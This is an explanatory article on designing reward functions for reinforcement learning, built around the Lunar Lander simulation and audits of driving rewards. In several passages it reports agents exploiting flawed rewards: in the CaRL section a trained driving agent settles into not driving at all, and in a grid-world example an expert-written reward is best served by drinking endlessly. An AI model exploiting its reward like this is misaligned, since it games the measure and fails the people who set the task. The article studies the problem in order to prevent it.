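# Balancing landing, precision and fuel efficiency in a single reward function

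## The landing task and a reward function for it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called a reward, and it gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. This suits tasks where people can recognise a good result more easily than they can write down the steps that lead to it. Landing a spacecraft is a standard teaching example. The craft should survive the touchdown, land in the intended place and use little fuel. Because the agent learns from a single number, somebody has to decide how to combine these three goals. The agent's behaviour depends on every part of that decision, including the parts that were given little thought.

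The usual small version of the task is Lunar Lander, a two-dimensional simulation by Oleg Klimov. It comes with Gymnasium, an open-source library that gives reinforcement-learning environments a standard interface so that researchers can compare results (Kallinteris, Krimmel and colleagues, 2024). The craft starts at the top centre of the screen with a random push. The ground below is uneven, with a flat landing pad in the middle between two flags. The simulation runs at 50 frames per second.

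At every frame, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state. The Farama Foundation's documentation page, *Lunar Lander*, lists eight numbers in the state: horizontal and vertical position relative to the pad, horizontal and vertical speed, angle, rate of turning, and two values that show whether each leg is touching the ground. The agent then picks one of four actions: do nothing, fire the main engine, fire the left side engine, or fire the right side engine.

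A policy is the rule that turns states into actions. A person can write one by hand, and the simulation's source file, *lunar_lander.py*, contains a short example. Roughly, it tilts the craft towards the pad, more steeply the further off the craft is or the faster it is drifting away, but never by more than 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees). It also sets a target height proportional to the remaining sideways distance, and at each frame it fires whichever engine corrects the larger error. In reinforcement learning, the policy is usually a neural network that is adjusted by training.

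An episode is one landing attempt. It ends when the craft comes to rest, its body hits the ground, or it drifts off the side of the screen. If none of these happens within 1,000 frames (twenty seconds), the simulation ends the episode.

After each frame the agent receives a reward, which is just a number and may be negative. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and training maximises the return (strictly, its average over the random starts). Most training methods discount the sum:

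return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂, … are the successive rewards, and γ, the discount factor, is a number no greater than 1. Each additional frame of delay multiplies a reward by γ. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) set γ to 0.99 in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, where they trained agents to share the controls of this lander with a partner. At fifty frames a second, a reward two seconds away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of its undiscounted value.

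Their agents each trained for at most 2.5 million frames, or a little over ten thousand attempted landings at the episode length they report, about 235 frames. An agent that starts from scratch has no information about gravity, engines or the purpose of a landing, and it can learn only from the rewards it receives in those attempts.

### Why the goals conflict

Most of the conflict comes from gravity. Engineers measure the work an engine does in a manoeuvre as delta-v, the total change of speed it produces, and propellant use rises with it. Take a vertical descent that starts at rest, ends at rest and lasts T seconds. Gravity adds g × T of downward speed over the flight, and the engine has to remove all of it:

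delta-v = g × T

When a craft descends straight down, the fuel it uses depends only on how long it stays up. Suppose the craft is 100 metres above the Moon, where g is 1.62 metres per second squared. If it sinks at a steady 1 metre per second, it needs about 100 seconds and 162 metres per second of delta-v. If its engine can produce thrust of twice its lunar weight, it could instead fall freely to 50 metres, reaching 12.7 metres per second, and then burn at full power the rest of the way. That takes 15.7 seconds and about 25 metres per second of delta-v, less than a sixth as much.

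If the engine lights half a second late on this lower-fuel path, the craft hits the ground at about 6.5 metres per second. It cannot brake harder to make up for the delay, because the plan already uses all the available thrust.

The survey *Advances in Trajectory Optimization for Space Vehicle Control* (2021) credits Meditch with finding the first closed-form solution for a fuel-optimal vertical descent, in 1964. It describes Pontryagin's maximum principle, a theorem about optimal control, as key to that work. By the same principle, the most fuel-efficient engine setting is always full throttle or off. The Farama Foundation gives this as the reason the standard Lunar Lander engine has no settings in between.

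*Powered Descent Trajectory Optimization of Chandrayaan-3 using Radau Collocation and Controllable Sets* (Kumar, Rallapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports how much extra propellant a safety margin required for India's Chandrayaan-3 landing of August 2023. The mission's engineers first computed the path that used the least propellant, on which thrust jumped between the engines' limits. They then checked this path against the simpler steering program that the lander would carry on board. The fine braking phase began several kilometres up, close to the edge of the region from which that program could still reach its target, and a modest error in position or speed there might have prevented it from doing so. The engineers therefore moved the start of this phase inwards until the margin was three standard deviations. This took an extra 25 kg of propellant, about 1.4 per cent of the craft's 1,729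 kg mass at the start of powered descent.

Kumar and colleagues picked the new point by minimising a weighted sum of propellant and negative safety margin. Methods outside reinforcement learning evidently also combine several goals into one number. Their lander also hovered on purpose near the surface, once for 12 seconds and once for up to 22 seconds while a camera looked for hazards. By the rule above, each second of hovering uses 1.62 metres per second of delta-v, so the two pauses together could use about 55 metres per second.

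Precision requires extra fuel for a different reason. To move sideways, a lander has to tilt and push, then tilt the other way and push again to stop. A craft that must shift 100 metres in 100 seconds needs a sideways speed of at least 1 metre per second, which it must first build up and then cancel. With only 10 seconds left, the same correction needs ten times the speed and ten times the delta-v. *Powered Descent Trajectory Guidance and Some Considerations for Human Lunar Landing* (Sostaric, 2007), an early study at NASA's Johnson Space Center of how to land astronauts within 100 metres of a target, likewise notes that the fuel needed to remove position errors rises rapidly during the final approach. A lander can limit this by arriving low and slow, with time to look around and correct. In Sostaric's plan, the engine therefore runs for 146 seconds at a thrust of only about 1.2 times the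 craft's lunar weight, so most of the thrust just holds the craft up. Sostaric notes that this comes "at the expense of fuel".

Precision can also work against safety. Correcting the craft's position close to the ground means tilting it when it should be upright, and sometimes the safest choice is to land off target.

Real landers can also run out of fuel. The Japanese company ispace (2023) lost its first lunar lander because the software calculated its altitude as zero when it was about 5 kilometres above the surface. The lander had slowed to under 1 metre per second, as planned, and at that speed the rest of the descent would have taken well over an hour. It kept descending until it ran out of propellant, and then it fell.

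An untrained policy that tumbles out of control can improve on safety, precision and fuel all at once, and much of early training probably consists of such improvements. The goals conflict once landings are already decent, because the remaining ways to save fuel are to come down faster or to stop steering.

### The reward, line by line

Lunar Lander settles these trades with a few lines of arithmetic. At every frame the code in *lunar_lander.py* computes a score for the state:

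score = −100 × distance from the pad − 100 × speed − 100 × tilt + 10 × legs on the ground

The reward for the frame is the change in that score, less a charge for the engines:

reward = (score now − score one frame ago) − 0.3 if the main engine fired − 0.03 if a side engine fired

On the last frame, the code replaces this number with +100 if the craft has come to rest, or with −100 if it has crashed or left the screen.

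*Distance* is the straight-line distance to the centre of the pad. The code divides the horizontal offset by half the screen's width and the height by half the screen's height, so the side edges lie at a distance of 1. *Speed* is the magnitude of the combined horizontal and vertical velocity, and *tilt* is the angle from upright in radians. A craft leaning by 0.4 radians therefore loses 40 points from its score and regains them when it straightens up.

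Although the three weights are all 100, the rescaling makes the reward treat horizontal and vertical directions differently. Because the screen is wider than it is tall, a given vertical distance counts one and a half times as much as the same horizontal distance. But horizontal speed counts one and a half times as much as vertical speed. This was probably not deliberate, since the Farama Foundation lists the inconsistent units among the known bugs.

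Each leg on the ground adds 10 points. A comment in the code explains the purpose: a craft that bounces off again loses them.

Each frame's reward includes the change in score since the previous frame, rather than the score itself. One reason is that an untrained agent almost never lands, and small rewards for progress give it something to learn from in the meantime. A convenient side effect is that the intermediate scores cancel over a whole episode, so the changes add up to the last score minus the first, whatever path the craft took.

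The penalty for firing an engine is small per frame, but continuous firing adds up to 15 points a second for the main engine and 1.5 for a side engine. In Lunar Lander's variable-throttle version, the penalty is proportional to power. Simmons and colleagues ran the side engines at 70 per cent, so their side-engine penalty was 0.021 points a frame.

On the last frame, the ±100 replaces the frame's reward. The code in the older source file does this, and the current documentation says "replaced (not added to)", but the description at the top of the older file presents the ±100 as an additional reward. The difference matters most in a crash, because the impact stops the craft suddenly, which improves the speed part of the score. If the agent kept that improvement after a hard impact, it would offset much of the penalty from the fall.

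To award the +100, the code checks only whether Box2D, the physics engine, has put the lander to sleep, which it does once the lander has stopped moving. A craft that settles on a hillside far from the flags receives the same +100 as one at the centre of the pad, so only the distance term rewards precision. On level ground, a landing at one of the flags (0.2 from the centre) scores 20 points less than a perfect one, and a landing halfway to the edge of the screen scores 50 less.

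Simmons and colleagues found this too lenient, since human players naturally aim between the flags. They subtract a further penalty from the +100 whenever the craft comes down outside the pad. With d as the horizontal distance from the centre, the penalty is zero up to d = 0.2 and beyond that

P(d) = 25 + 93.75 × (d − 0.2)

which gives 25 points just outside the flags and 100 at the edge of the screen. Halfway to the edge it comes to about 53, and this roughly doubles the cost of the miss.

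Fuel in Lunar Lander is infinite, according to the documentation, which lets an agent learn to fly before it learns to land. Using fuel lowers the agent's reward, but the agent can never run out and crash, as ispace's lander did.

People who know the environment well still get these two points wrong. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020), which uses Lunar Lander as a test bed, describes a lander that plummets when its fuel runs out and earns its landing reward by coming down on the pad, but neither rule is in the code.

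### Adding up one clean landing

The constants in the source file are enough to calculate the reward for a good landing. The craft starts directly above the pad at a height of 9.4 simulation units, and half the screen's height is 6.67 units, so its starting distance is 9.4 / 6.67 = 1.41. This example assumes that the craft starts upright with no speed, fires the main engine for 100 frames, hardly uses the side engines, and comes to rest upright on both legs at the exact centre of the pad.

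| Reward term | Score at the start | Score at rest | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | −141 | 0 | +141 |
| Speed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tilt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Legs on the ground | 0 | +20 | +20 |
| Main engine, 100 frames at 0.3 | | | −30 |
| Last frame | | | +100 |
| Total | | | +231 |

The change in the score accounts for 161 points, and the whole landing comes to about 231. This total is an undiscounted sum, as in the documentation. The assumption of 100 engine frames is reasonable because a comment in the code gives the hand-written policy's fuel penalty as about 30 points. Under the documentation's threshold of 200 points for a solution, this landing passes by about 31 points.

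The random push at the start affects the total score somewhat. It gives the craft an initial speed, which lowers its starting score. A craft that then lands and stops regains those points, even though they don't reflect a better landing. Based on the size of the push and the mass of the craft, the effect is roughly 100 points at most. Two equally good landings can therefore differ by tens of points because of how they began, so comparing policies requires the same set of starts for each. Simmons and colleagues used fifty starts.

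Missing the pad loses surprisingly few points on this tally. If the ground is level and everything else is unchanged, a landing halfway to the edge of the screen totals 181. One just short of the edge totals a little over 131, even though it misses the pad by about four times the pad's half-width.

### Four numbers before they become one

The single reward hides which goal earned what. MO-Gymnasium, a companion library for problems with several objectives, keeps the parts separate. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander* page describes the same simulation with a reward of four numbers at each frame:

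- landing: +100 for a successful landing, −100 for a crash
- shaping: the change in the score
- main-engine fuel: between 0 and −1
- side-engine fuel: between 0 and −1

The fuel entries are raw amounts, with no penalty weights applied. The clean landing above gives (100, 161, −100, 0).

The ordinary reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew, 2025) gives the weights as 1, 1, 0.3 and 0.03, and 100 + 161 − 30 − 0 is again 231. Combining the numbers this way is called scalarisation, a term that covers any rule for turning scores on several goals into one number. A weighted sum is the linear case and by far the most common.

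Scalarisation is needed because a list of separate scores often doesn't determine which of two policies is better. One may land closer to the target while the other burns less fuel, and a training method that maximises a single number needs a ranking. According to Teoh and colleagues, many popular benchmarks inherently have several goals and combine them into a single reward through "hidden scalarization functions". Their example is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose reward combines forward speed, a penalty for effort and a bonus for staying up, with weights of 1.5, 0.001 and 1. Whoever chose those weights decided how much extra effort a gain in speed justifies, and someone who only downloads the benchmark may never notice that this was a choice.

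The four numbers do not quite match the three goals, either. Fuel has two entries and a safe landing has one, but precision is combined with speed, tilt and leg contact in the shaping entry. Measuring precision separately requires splitting that entry further. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) does this with separate weights for distance, contact, speed and tilt. It leaves the fuel penalty unchanged, on the grounds that fuel consumption is a physical property of the craft.

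Two landings on level ground, neither using the side engines, show how much adding the terms can hide. One craft descends slowly, fires the main engine for 200 frames and stops at the exact centre of the pad, which gives (100, 161, −200, 0). The other fires for 100 frames and comes to rest at a distance of 0.3, well outside the flags, giving (100, 131, −100, 0). With the standard weights, both total 201 and count as solutions, so a training method that uses only the total does not favour the landing that reached the pad.

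## Deciding how much of one goal is worth how much of another

The tie between those two landings implies that two extra seconds of main-engine burn are as bad as coming to rest well outside the flags, though probably nobody asked whether that is true. A designer who wants the weights to reflect a considered judgment has to decide how the two compare before setting them.

The designer needs to identify the goals before weighting them. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) have the designer list everything the agent should do, then ask why each item matters until there is no deeper reason to give. In their driving example, "avoid tolls" and "take fuel efficient routes" are both ways of minimising cost. For the lander, coming down slowly and staying upright are ways of surviving the touchdown. They may be useful as shaping rewards (helper terms that guide learning),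 but only survival, precision and fuel need their own weights.

### Required, good enough and graded goals

A little more of each goal is not always worth the same amount.

The craft must survive, and no saving in propellant makes up for losing it, so this goal is most naturally written as a limit on the crash rate. A later section covers such limits. Even so, more safety usually means giving up some of another goal. The Chandrayaan-3 engineers gave up propellant for a safety margin, but only up to three standard deviations.

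Once the craft is between the flags, getting closer to the centre matters little, but Lunar Lander's distance term takes off 100 points per unit of distance everywhere. Suppose one policy always lands at 0.3, just outside the flags, while another lands at the exact centre half the time and at 0.6 the other half. Both lose 30 points on average, although the consistent policy never reaches the pad. The extra penalty that Simmons and colleagues apply outside the flags correctly favours the erratic policy, but by only 3.1 points, since it averages 34.4 points for the consistent policy and 31.3 for the erratic one. A designer who cares mainly about reaching the pad would want a much bigger increase in the penalty at the flags.

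*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem with rewards for progress along a route. A car that always stops halfway makes as much progress, on average, as one that completes half its trips and never starts the others, but the researchers say they would prefer the second.

Fuel is graded, meaning that burning less is always slightly better and no particular amount is enough.

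### Weights as exchange rates

If a designer multiplies every weight by ten, every return grows tenfold and the same policies come out on top. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give the general rule. The ranking of policies stays the same whenever

new average return = α × old average return + β

where α is positive and both constants are the same for every policy. Adding a constant to each frame's reward doesn't qualify, because longer episodes collect it more often.

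Only the ratios of the weights affect which policy is best, so a reward with four weights has three ratios to choose. The overall size of the weights can still affect training. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues suspect that large rewards combined with a high learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the policy) make it harder for training to settle. That is a reason to rescale all the weights by the same factor, which keeps their ratios the same.

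Each ratio sets how much of one goal is worth giving up for one unit of another. In Lunar Lander, each frame of main-engine fire carries a penalty of 0.3, so dividing the other penalties by 0.3 converts them into an equivalent number of frames.

| Change in the landing | Points lost | Equivalent main-engine frames |
|---|---|---|
| One more side-engine frame | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| Stopping at a flag instead of the centre | 20 | 67 |
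| Stopping halfway to the edge of the screen | 50 | 167 |
| −100 on the last frame instead of +100 | 200 | 667 |

At 50 frames a second, the difference between landing and crashing on the last frame is worth about 13 seconds of continuous burn. That seems cheap for a spacecraft. (A real crash in the simulation usually costs somewhat more, because the craft also misses the points for slowing down and for leg contact.)

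Leaving a goal out of the reward function gives it a weight of zero. Lunar Lander has no time penalty, so a slow descent loses reward only for the fuel it uses.

Knox and colleagues suggest making the trade-offs explicit by expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms can be added without weights. They were surprised by how many non-financial outcomes already have a price. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure that agencies use to weigh small reductions in the risk of death against their cost. For a lander, the corresponding figures would be the cost of replacing the craft and its payload, and the value of whatever the saved propellant could do instead.

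### A careful policy and a tight one

An invented example shows how a fuel price can buy crashes. A safe landing earns +100, a crash earns −100, and each frame of engine fire costs c points. There are no other terms. A careful policy fires for 100 frames and crashes in 1 per cent of its attempts. A tight policy comes down faster, fires for only 60 frames and crashes in 5 per cent. Their average returns are

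careful: 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 100 − 100c = 98 − 100c

tight: 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 − 60c = 90 − 60c

The two policies score the same when 8 = 40c, so at c = 0.2. At a penalty of 0.1, the careful policy leads by 88 to 84. At 0.3, which is Lunar Lander's penalty for firing the main engine, the tight policy leads by 72 to 68, so successful training would produce a lander that crashes five times as often as the careful one.

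Over a hundred attempts, the tight policy saves 4,000 engine frames but loses four more craft, which is 1,000 frames saved per extra crash. A crash scores 200 points less than a landing, equivalent to the penalty for 667 frames at c = 0.3. Losing one craft to save 1,000 frames therefore increases the total reward.

A team can avoid this by first deciding how much extra fuel it would burn to prevent one crash. If it would burn at most 5,000 extra frames, then c = 200 / 5,000 = 0.04, and the careful policy scores higher, 94 to 87.6. The team could instead keep c at 0.3 and widen the gap between landing and crashing to 1,500 points.

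In this example, only the gap between the landing and crash rewards matters, so rewards of +200 and 0, or of 0 and −200, would produce the same tie at 0.2. The individual values also matter once an episode can end in a third way. A lander that hovers until time runs out gets neither reward. Ignoring fuel, it scores the same as one that crashes under +200 and 0, and the same as one that lands under 0 and −200.

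### When the goals can be added at all

So far the reward has been a sum, which is only right if the value of each goal doesn't depend on how the others turned out. Decision analysts call the exact condition additive independence. It is part of multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. A utility is a score chosen so that the better of two gambles has the higher average score. Training maximises an average return, so the return has to work as a utility.

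The lecture slides *Multiattribute Utility Theory* define the condition with two coin tosses. Let x₁ and x₁′ be two levels of one goal, and x₂ and x₂′ two levels of another. One toss gives either (x₁, x₂) or (x₁′, x₂′). The other gives either (x₁, x₂′) or (x₁′, x₂). Each level is equally likely in both tosses, and only the pairing differs. If a person is indifferent between such tosses for all choices of levels, the utility is a weighted sum:

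u(x₁, x₂) = k × u₁(x₁) + (1 − k) × u₂(x₂)

The lander fails this test. Suppose one coin flip leads to either a safe landing on the pad or a crash far from it, and another leads to either a safe landing far from the pad or a crash on it. With either flip, half the craft survive and half come down on the pad, so any weighted sum gives the two flips the same average. Almost any mission team would choose the first, because accuracy has no value if the craft crashes. Saved fuel fails the test for the same reason.

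Lunar Lander's reward does add precision in this way. If two craft hit the ground equally hard, the one that crashes at the centre of the pad scores 50 points more than the one that crashes halfway to the edge. The difference is the same for safe landings.

Additive utility is only a special case of the forms that Keeney (1971), in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, derived from weaker assumptions. One such form, which also appears in the slides, is

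u(x₁, x₂) = g(x₁) + h(x₁) × u₂(x₂)

Here x₁ can stand for whether the craft landed or crashed, and x₂ for its precision. The designer sets g to +100 for a landing and −100 for a crash, and h to 1 for a landing and 0 for a crash. Precision then adds to the reward only if the craft lands, and the designer can treat saved fuel the same way.

With fuel there is a trap. It is tempting to keep the charge of c per frame and simply waive it after a crash, but that makes crashing cheaper. At c = 0.3, a craft that has already fired for more than 667 frames would then score less for landing than for crashing. A safer version pays a bonus for fuel left over from a budget, never below zero, and only after a landing. With a budget of 200 frames, the earlier comparison becomes

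careful: 0.99 × (100 + 100c) − 1 = 98 + 99c

tight: 0.95 × (100 + 140c) − 5 = 90 + 133c

The tie moves from a weight of 0.2 to about 0.235, whereas with the waived penalty it would have moved down to about 0.19. A weight of 0.3 still favours the tight policy, so making the reward conditional on success does not remove the need to choose a sensible weight. The agent's state must also include the fuel burned so far. Lunar Lander's eight-number state does not, so the designer would have to add it.

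Multiplying terms is another way to make one goal depend on another. In the driving system *CaRL* (2025), the reward at each step is the share of the route completed in that step, multiplied by penalty factors between 0 and 1 for lesser faults. Serious faults end the episode, so the car gets no reward for the rest of the route. A stationary car gets no reward, however well it is positioned. The researchers also trained an agent with an earlier reward, Roach, which rewards position and heading as well as speed. In one training set-up, that agent settled into not driving at all on many routes, because a stationary car still received good position and heading rewards.

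### The crash rates that published driving rewards accept

Knox and colleagues checked whether published reward functions make sensible trade-offs between goals. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely, mostly by writing to the researchers for missing details. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the return of three simple outcomes: a full drive, a drive that goes well until a crash halfway through, and a car that stays parked.

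They first checked whether each reward function ranked the outcomes correctly. Presumably everyone would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return. The table shows three of those seven and, in the last row, one of the two that ranked the outcomes correctly.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Parked | Full drive |
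|---|---|---|---|
| Original CARLA simulator benchmark | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout in CARLA | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Urban driving in CARLA | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The CARLA benchmark gave one point per metre of progress and deducted 0.00002 points for total collision damage, so wrecking the car cancelled out only 0.02 millimetres of progress. A car that crashed halfway through a drive lost far more by missing the second half, but it still scored much higher than a car that stayed parked.

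A reward function can rank outcomes in the right order and still favor a dangerous policy. In an example from a 2025 paper by Muslimani and colleagues, a successful drive returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. The order is correct, but a policy that crashes one time in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, more than staying parked returns.

Knox and colleagues therefore calculated an indifference point for each of the two remaining rewards. This is the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have the same average return:

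G(parked) = p × G(full drive) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

For the intersection reward, p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835, or about five successful crossings per crash. The crossing is roughly 20 metres long and each crash happens halfway, so the distance driven per crash is (0.835 / 0.165 + 0.5) × 0.02 km, about 0.11 km. The other reward, for driving among pedestrians, gives 1.02 km per crash.

Part of the intersection result comes from the episode's time limit, which looks unrelated to safety. A waiting car loses 0.01 points per 0.2-second step, and the episode ends after 20 seconds. The same study used a 60-second limit for crossings with a blocked view. With everything else unchanged, the longer limit lowers the return for staying parked to −3 and the indifference point to 0.65, or fewer than two successful crossings per crash.

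For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers travel between police-reported collisions. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would score driving above parking at 2,000 times the crash rate of a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

These figures are rough because the team had to assume some path lengths and speeds, and one of the nine tasks was a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply. They also don't predict how often a trained car would crash, since a full drive always scored more than a crash. The relative weight of a crash matters when the safe choice is to wait. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a case from the audit in which an obstacle blocks the road and the penalty for lack of progress keeps growing until hitting the obstacle would lose less reward than waiting.

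The audit found other faults. At least 13 of the 19 publications rewarded ways of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, rather than outcomes. All eight teams that described their design process adjusted the reward by trial and error. Only one of the ten closely examined publications fully stated its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode.

The same test works on the lander. Suppose the craft in the invented example could abort to orbit for a return of 0. Ignoring fuel, an attempt with success rate p has an average return of 100p − 100(1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above one half. With a reward of 100 for landing and an equal penalty for crashing, a landing that fails 49 times in 100 is therefore still worth trying. If a team would attempt a landing only at a success rate of 99 per cent or better, the crash penalty has to be 9,900 points.

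An agent facing such a penalty may never try to land, because early in training nearly every attempt fails. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They suggest starting from a policy that is already fairly good, or beginning with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Both aids are temporary, and the final reward keeps the crash penalty that people actually want.

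Later work on driving rewards has found similar problems. Abouelazm and colleagues report that many rewards still use a fixed collision penalty, the same for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed, and that its effect depends heavily on the size of the other terms. Nine of the publications they reviewed had no term for comfort. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a way to find some of these faults before training, by searching a model of the car and its reward for situations that break a stated rule and reporting any it finds to the designer. One of the rules is that no reward may increase once the situation is unsafe, which is close to rewarding the lander only when it succeeds.

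### Whether people can name a price

All this assumes that somebody can say how many frames of engine use a crash is worth, and there is good reason to doubt that. Booth and colleagues asked 30 reinforcement-learning experts to write a reward for an agent in a small grid world, where the agent had to stay fed but could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The reward had just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry and thirsty, yet 53 per cent of the experts wrote one whose best policy was not the intended one. For instance, if the reward for not being thirsty is too high, the best policy is to stand by the water and keep drinking.

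Booth and colleagues trace some of the errors to people judging each situation separately, when training maximises total reward. Lunar Lander's small per-frame fuel penalty makes the same mistake easy. The experts in their study were also trying to make learning fast, so the result doesn't test only whether people can say how much one goal is worth relative to another.

Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object for a different reason. Engineers who choose the weights for a reservoir are deciding how much flood risk a region should accept in return for irrigation, and that decision belongs to a government. The engineers are also guessing at the effect, since doubling the weight on power output need not double the power. Hayes and colleagues would rather compute a range of good policies first and let the decision-makers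 choose among them. This is a serious alternative when training many policies is practical. The decision-makers still have to trade one goal against another, but they can see how much of each goal a policy achieves before choosing it.

Letting people compare whole outcomes instead of naming a number partly answers both objections, because each answer narrows the range of possible values of c. Suppose a team prefers the careful policy to the tight one. With landing and crashing fixed at ±100, c must be below 0.2. The team then considers a still more cautious policy that fires for 250 frames and crashes in 0.5 per cent of attempts, for an average of 99 − 250c. If they say the extra fuel isn't worth it, c must be above 1/150, or about 0.007. Shi and Knox build their method on such "would you rather" questions about invented outcomes, and the section on choosing weights covers how a program can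 learn weights from the answers.

Limited evidence suggests that people choose better weights when they are told how well those weights match an expert's preferences. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set eight weights for Lunar Lander. All of them watched 15 pairs of landing clips with an expert's preferred clip marked, and could see the return their weights gave each clip. Six also received a score, from −1 to 1, for how well their weights agreed with the expert's choices. Agents trained on these six participants' rewards touched the pad in 63 per cent of test landings, compared with 20 per cent for the other five.

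With groups this small, one person can change the result. The control group's average of 0.20 has a standard error of 0.20. If that was calculated across the five participants, one participant's reward must have worked nearly every time and the other four almost never. Both groups could also see the expert's comparisons, so the study is stronger evidence for the benefit of a running score than for the benefit of comparing outcomes.

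Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested something closer to the objection, but with a language model in place of a person. Given a very detailed written description of the desired reward, the model often produced a reward function no better aligned than the one it produced without a description. Weights fitted to choices between imagined outcomes came much closer to the desired reward. Each pair of outcomes differed in at most two features, because the researchers expected such choices to be easier to judge. The choices came from a known reward function or a language model, so the study doesn't show how well people would answer the same questions.

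Comparisons between single clips also can't determine how large the lander's crash penalty should be. Any viewer prefers a clip of a safe landing to a clip of a crash, however much fuel the landing used, so the answer only puts a lower bound on the penalty. It is the same whether a crash counts as much as 1,000 engine frames or 100,000. To set the penalty, people have to compare crash rates, for example by judging whether saving 40 engine frames on every flight is worth losing four more craft in a hundred.

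## What a weighted sum can and cannot express

People who compare whole policies may agree on a compromise, such as landing fairly close to the centre of the pad for a moderate amount of fuel. For some compromises, no set of weights produces the agreed behaviour, however many the designer tries.

### The Pareto front

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. If two landers are equally safe, the one that fires its engine for 100 frames and stops at a flag dominates the one that fires for 150 frames and stops further out. Neither of the two tied landings at the end of the first section dominates the other, because one used less fuel and the other was closer.

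The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. On the front, improving one goal means giving up some of another. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, show that almost any sensible scoring rule selects a policy on the front, as long as the overall score rises whenever one goal improves and the others stay the same. A weighted sum with positive weights meets this condition, so it always selects a policy on the front, but it can't reach every policy there.

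### A compromise that no weight selects

Suppose training can produce only three policies. Each has a score from 0 to 10 for precision and another for fuel saving:

P = (10, 0), Q = (4, 4), R = (0, 10)

P lands at the exact centre and burns a great deal of fuel, R saves fuel and ignores the pad, and Q does a bit of both. None dominates another, so all three are on the front. With a weight w on precision and 1 − w on fuel saving, their totals are

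P: 10w

Q: 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4

R: 10(1 − w)

| Weight on precision | P | Q | R | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | R |
| 0.49 | 4.9 | 4 | 5.1 | R |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | P and R tie |
| 0.51 | 5.1 | 4 | 4.9 | P |
| 0.8 | 8 | 4 | 2 | P |

The totals of P and R always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, and Q, whose total is always 4, never comes first. If a designer slowly raised the weight on precision, the lander would ignore the pad until the weight was just past 0.5, then use as much fuel as it needed to reach the centre. Changing the training method or taking smaller steps around 0.5 would not remove this jump.

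A graph with precision on the horizontal axis and fuel saving on the vertical axis shows why. All outcomes with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the total means sliding this line outwards, at the same slope, as far as it can go while still touching an available point. Changing the weights tilts the line, but the last point it touches is always on the outer edge of the set, where a string pulled tight around the points would rest. The string runs straight from P to R through (5, 5), and Q is inside it.

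Mathematicians call this outer edge the convex hull. A front is convex if it bulges outwards everywhere and concave where it has a dent. If Q were (6, 6), it would lie outside the line from P to R, and any precision weight between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

Roijers and colleagues give a similar example, in which a mining company chooses among three sites for two minerals. One site has only the first mineral, another has only the second, and the third has some of both but less overall. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it serves two kinds of client, even if no pair of prices per kilo makes it the most valuable.

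The trade-off curve can also have a dent between the careful and tight landers from the previous section (100 engine frames and 1 per cent crashes, against 60 frames and 5 per cent). Suppose a middle policy fires for 80 frames and crashes in 3.5 per cent of attempts. With landing and crashing at ±100 and a fuel penalty of c per frame, its average return is 93 − 80c. It beats the tight policy only if c is below 0.15 and the careful policy only if c is above 0.25, so no fuel penalty makes it the best of the three. If it crashed in 2 per cent of attempts, any penalty between 0.1 and 0.3 would make it the best.

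### Scoring a policy by its worst shortfall

Chebyshev scalarisation can select Q. It starts from an ideal point made up of the best available score on each goal, here (10, 10), which no single policy has to achieve. For each policy, the designer multiplies its shortfall on each goal by that goal's weight and keeps only the largest result:

worst shortfall = the larger of w × (10 − precision) and (1 − w) × (10 − fuel saving)

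The best policy is the one with the smallest worst shortfall. With equal weights, the worst shortfall is 5 for P and R and 3 for Q, so Q is best. Q remains best at any precision weight between 0.375 and 0.625. On the graph, outcomes with the same worst shortfall lie on a line with a right-angled corner, which can reach points inside a dent that a straight line would miss.

Roijers and colleagues add a very small multiple of the ordinary weighted shortfalls, which separates policies whose worst shortfalls are equal when one does better on another goal. With this addition, every policy on the Pareto front is best for some choice of weights.

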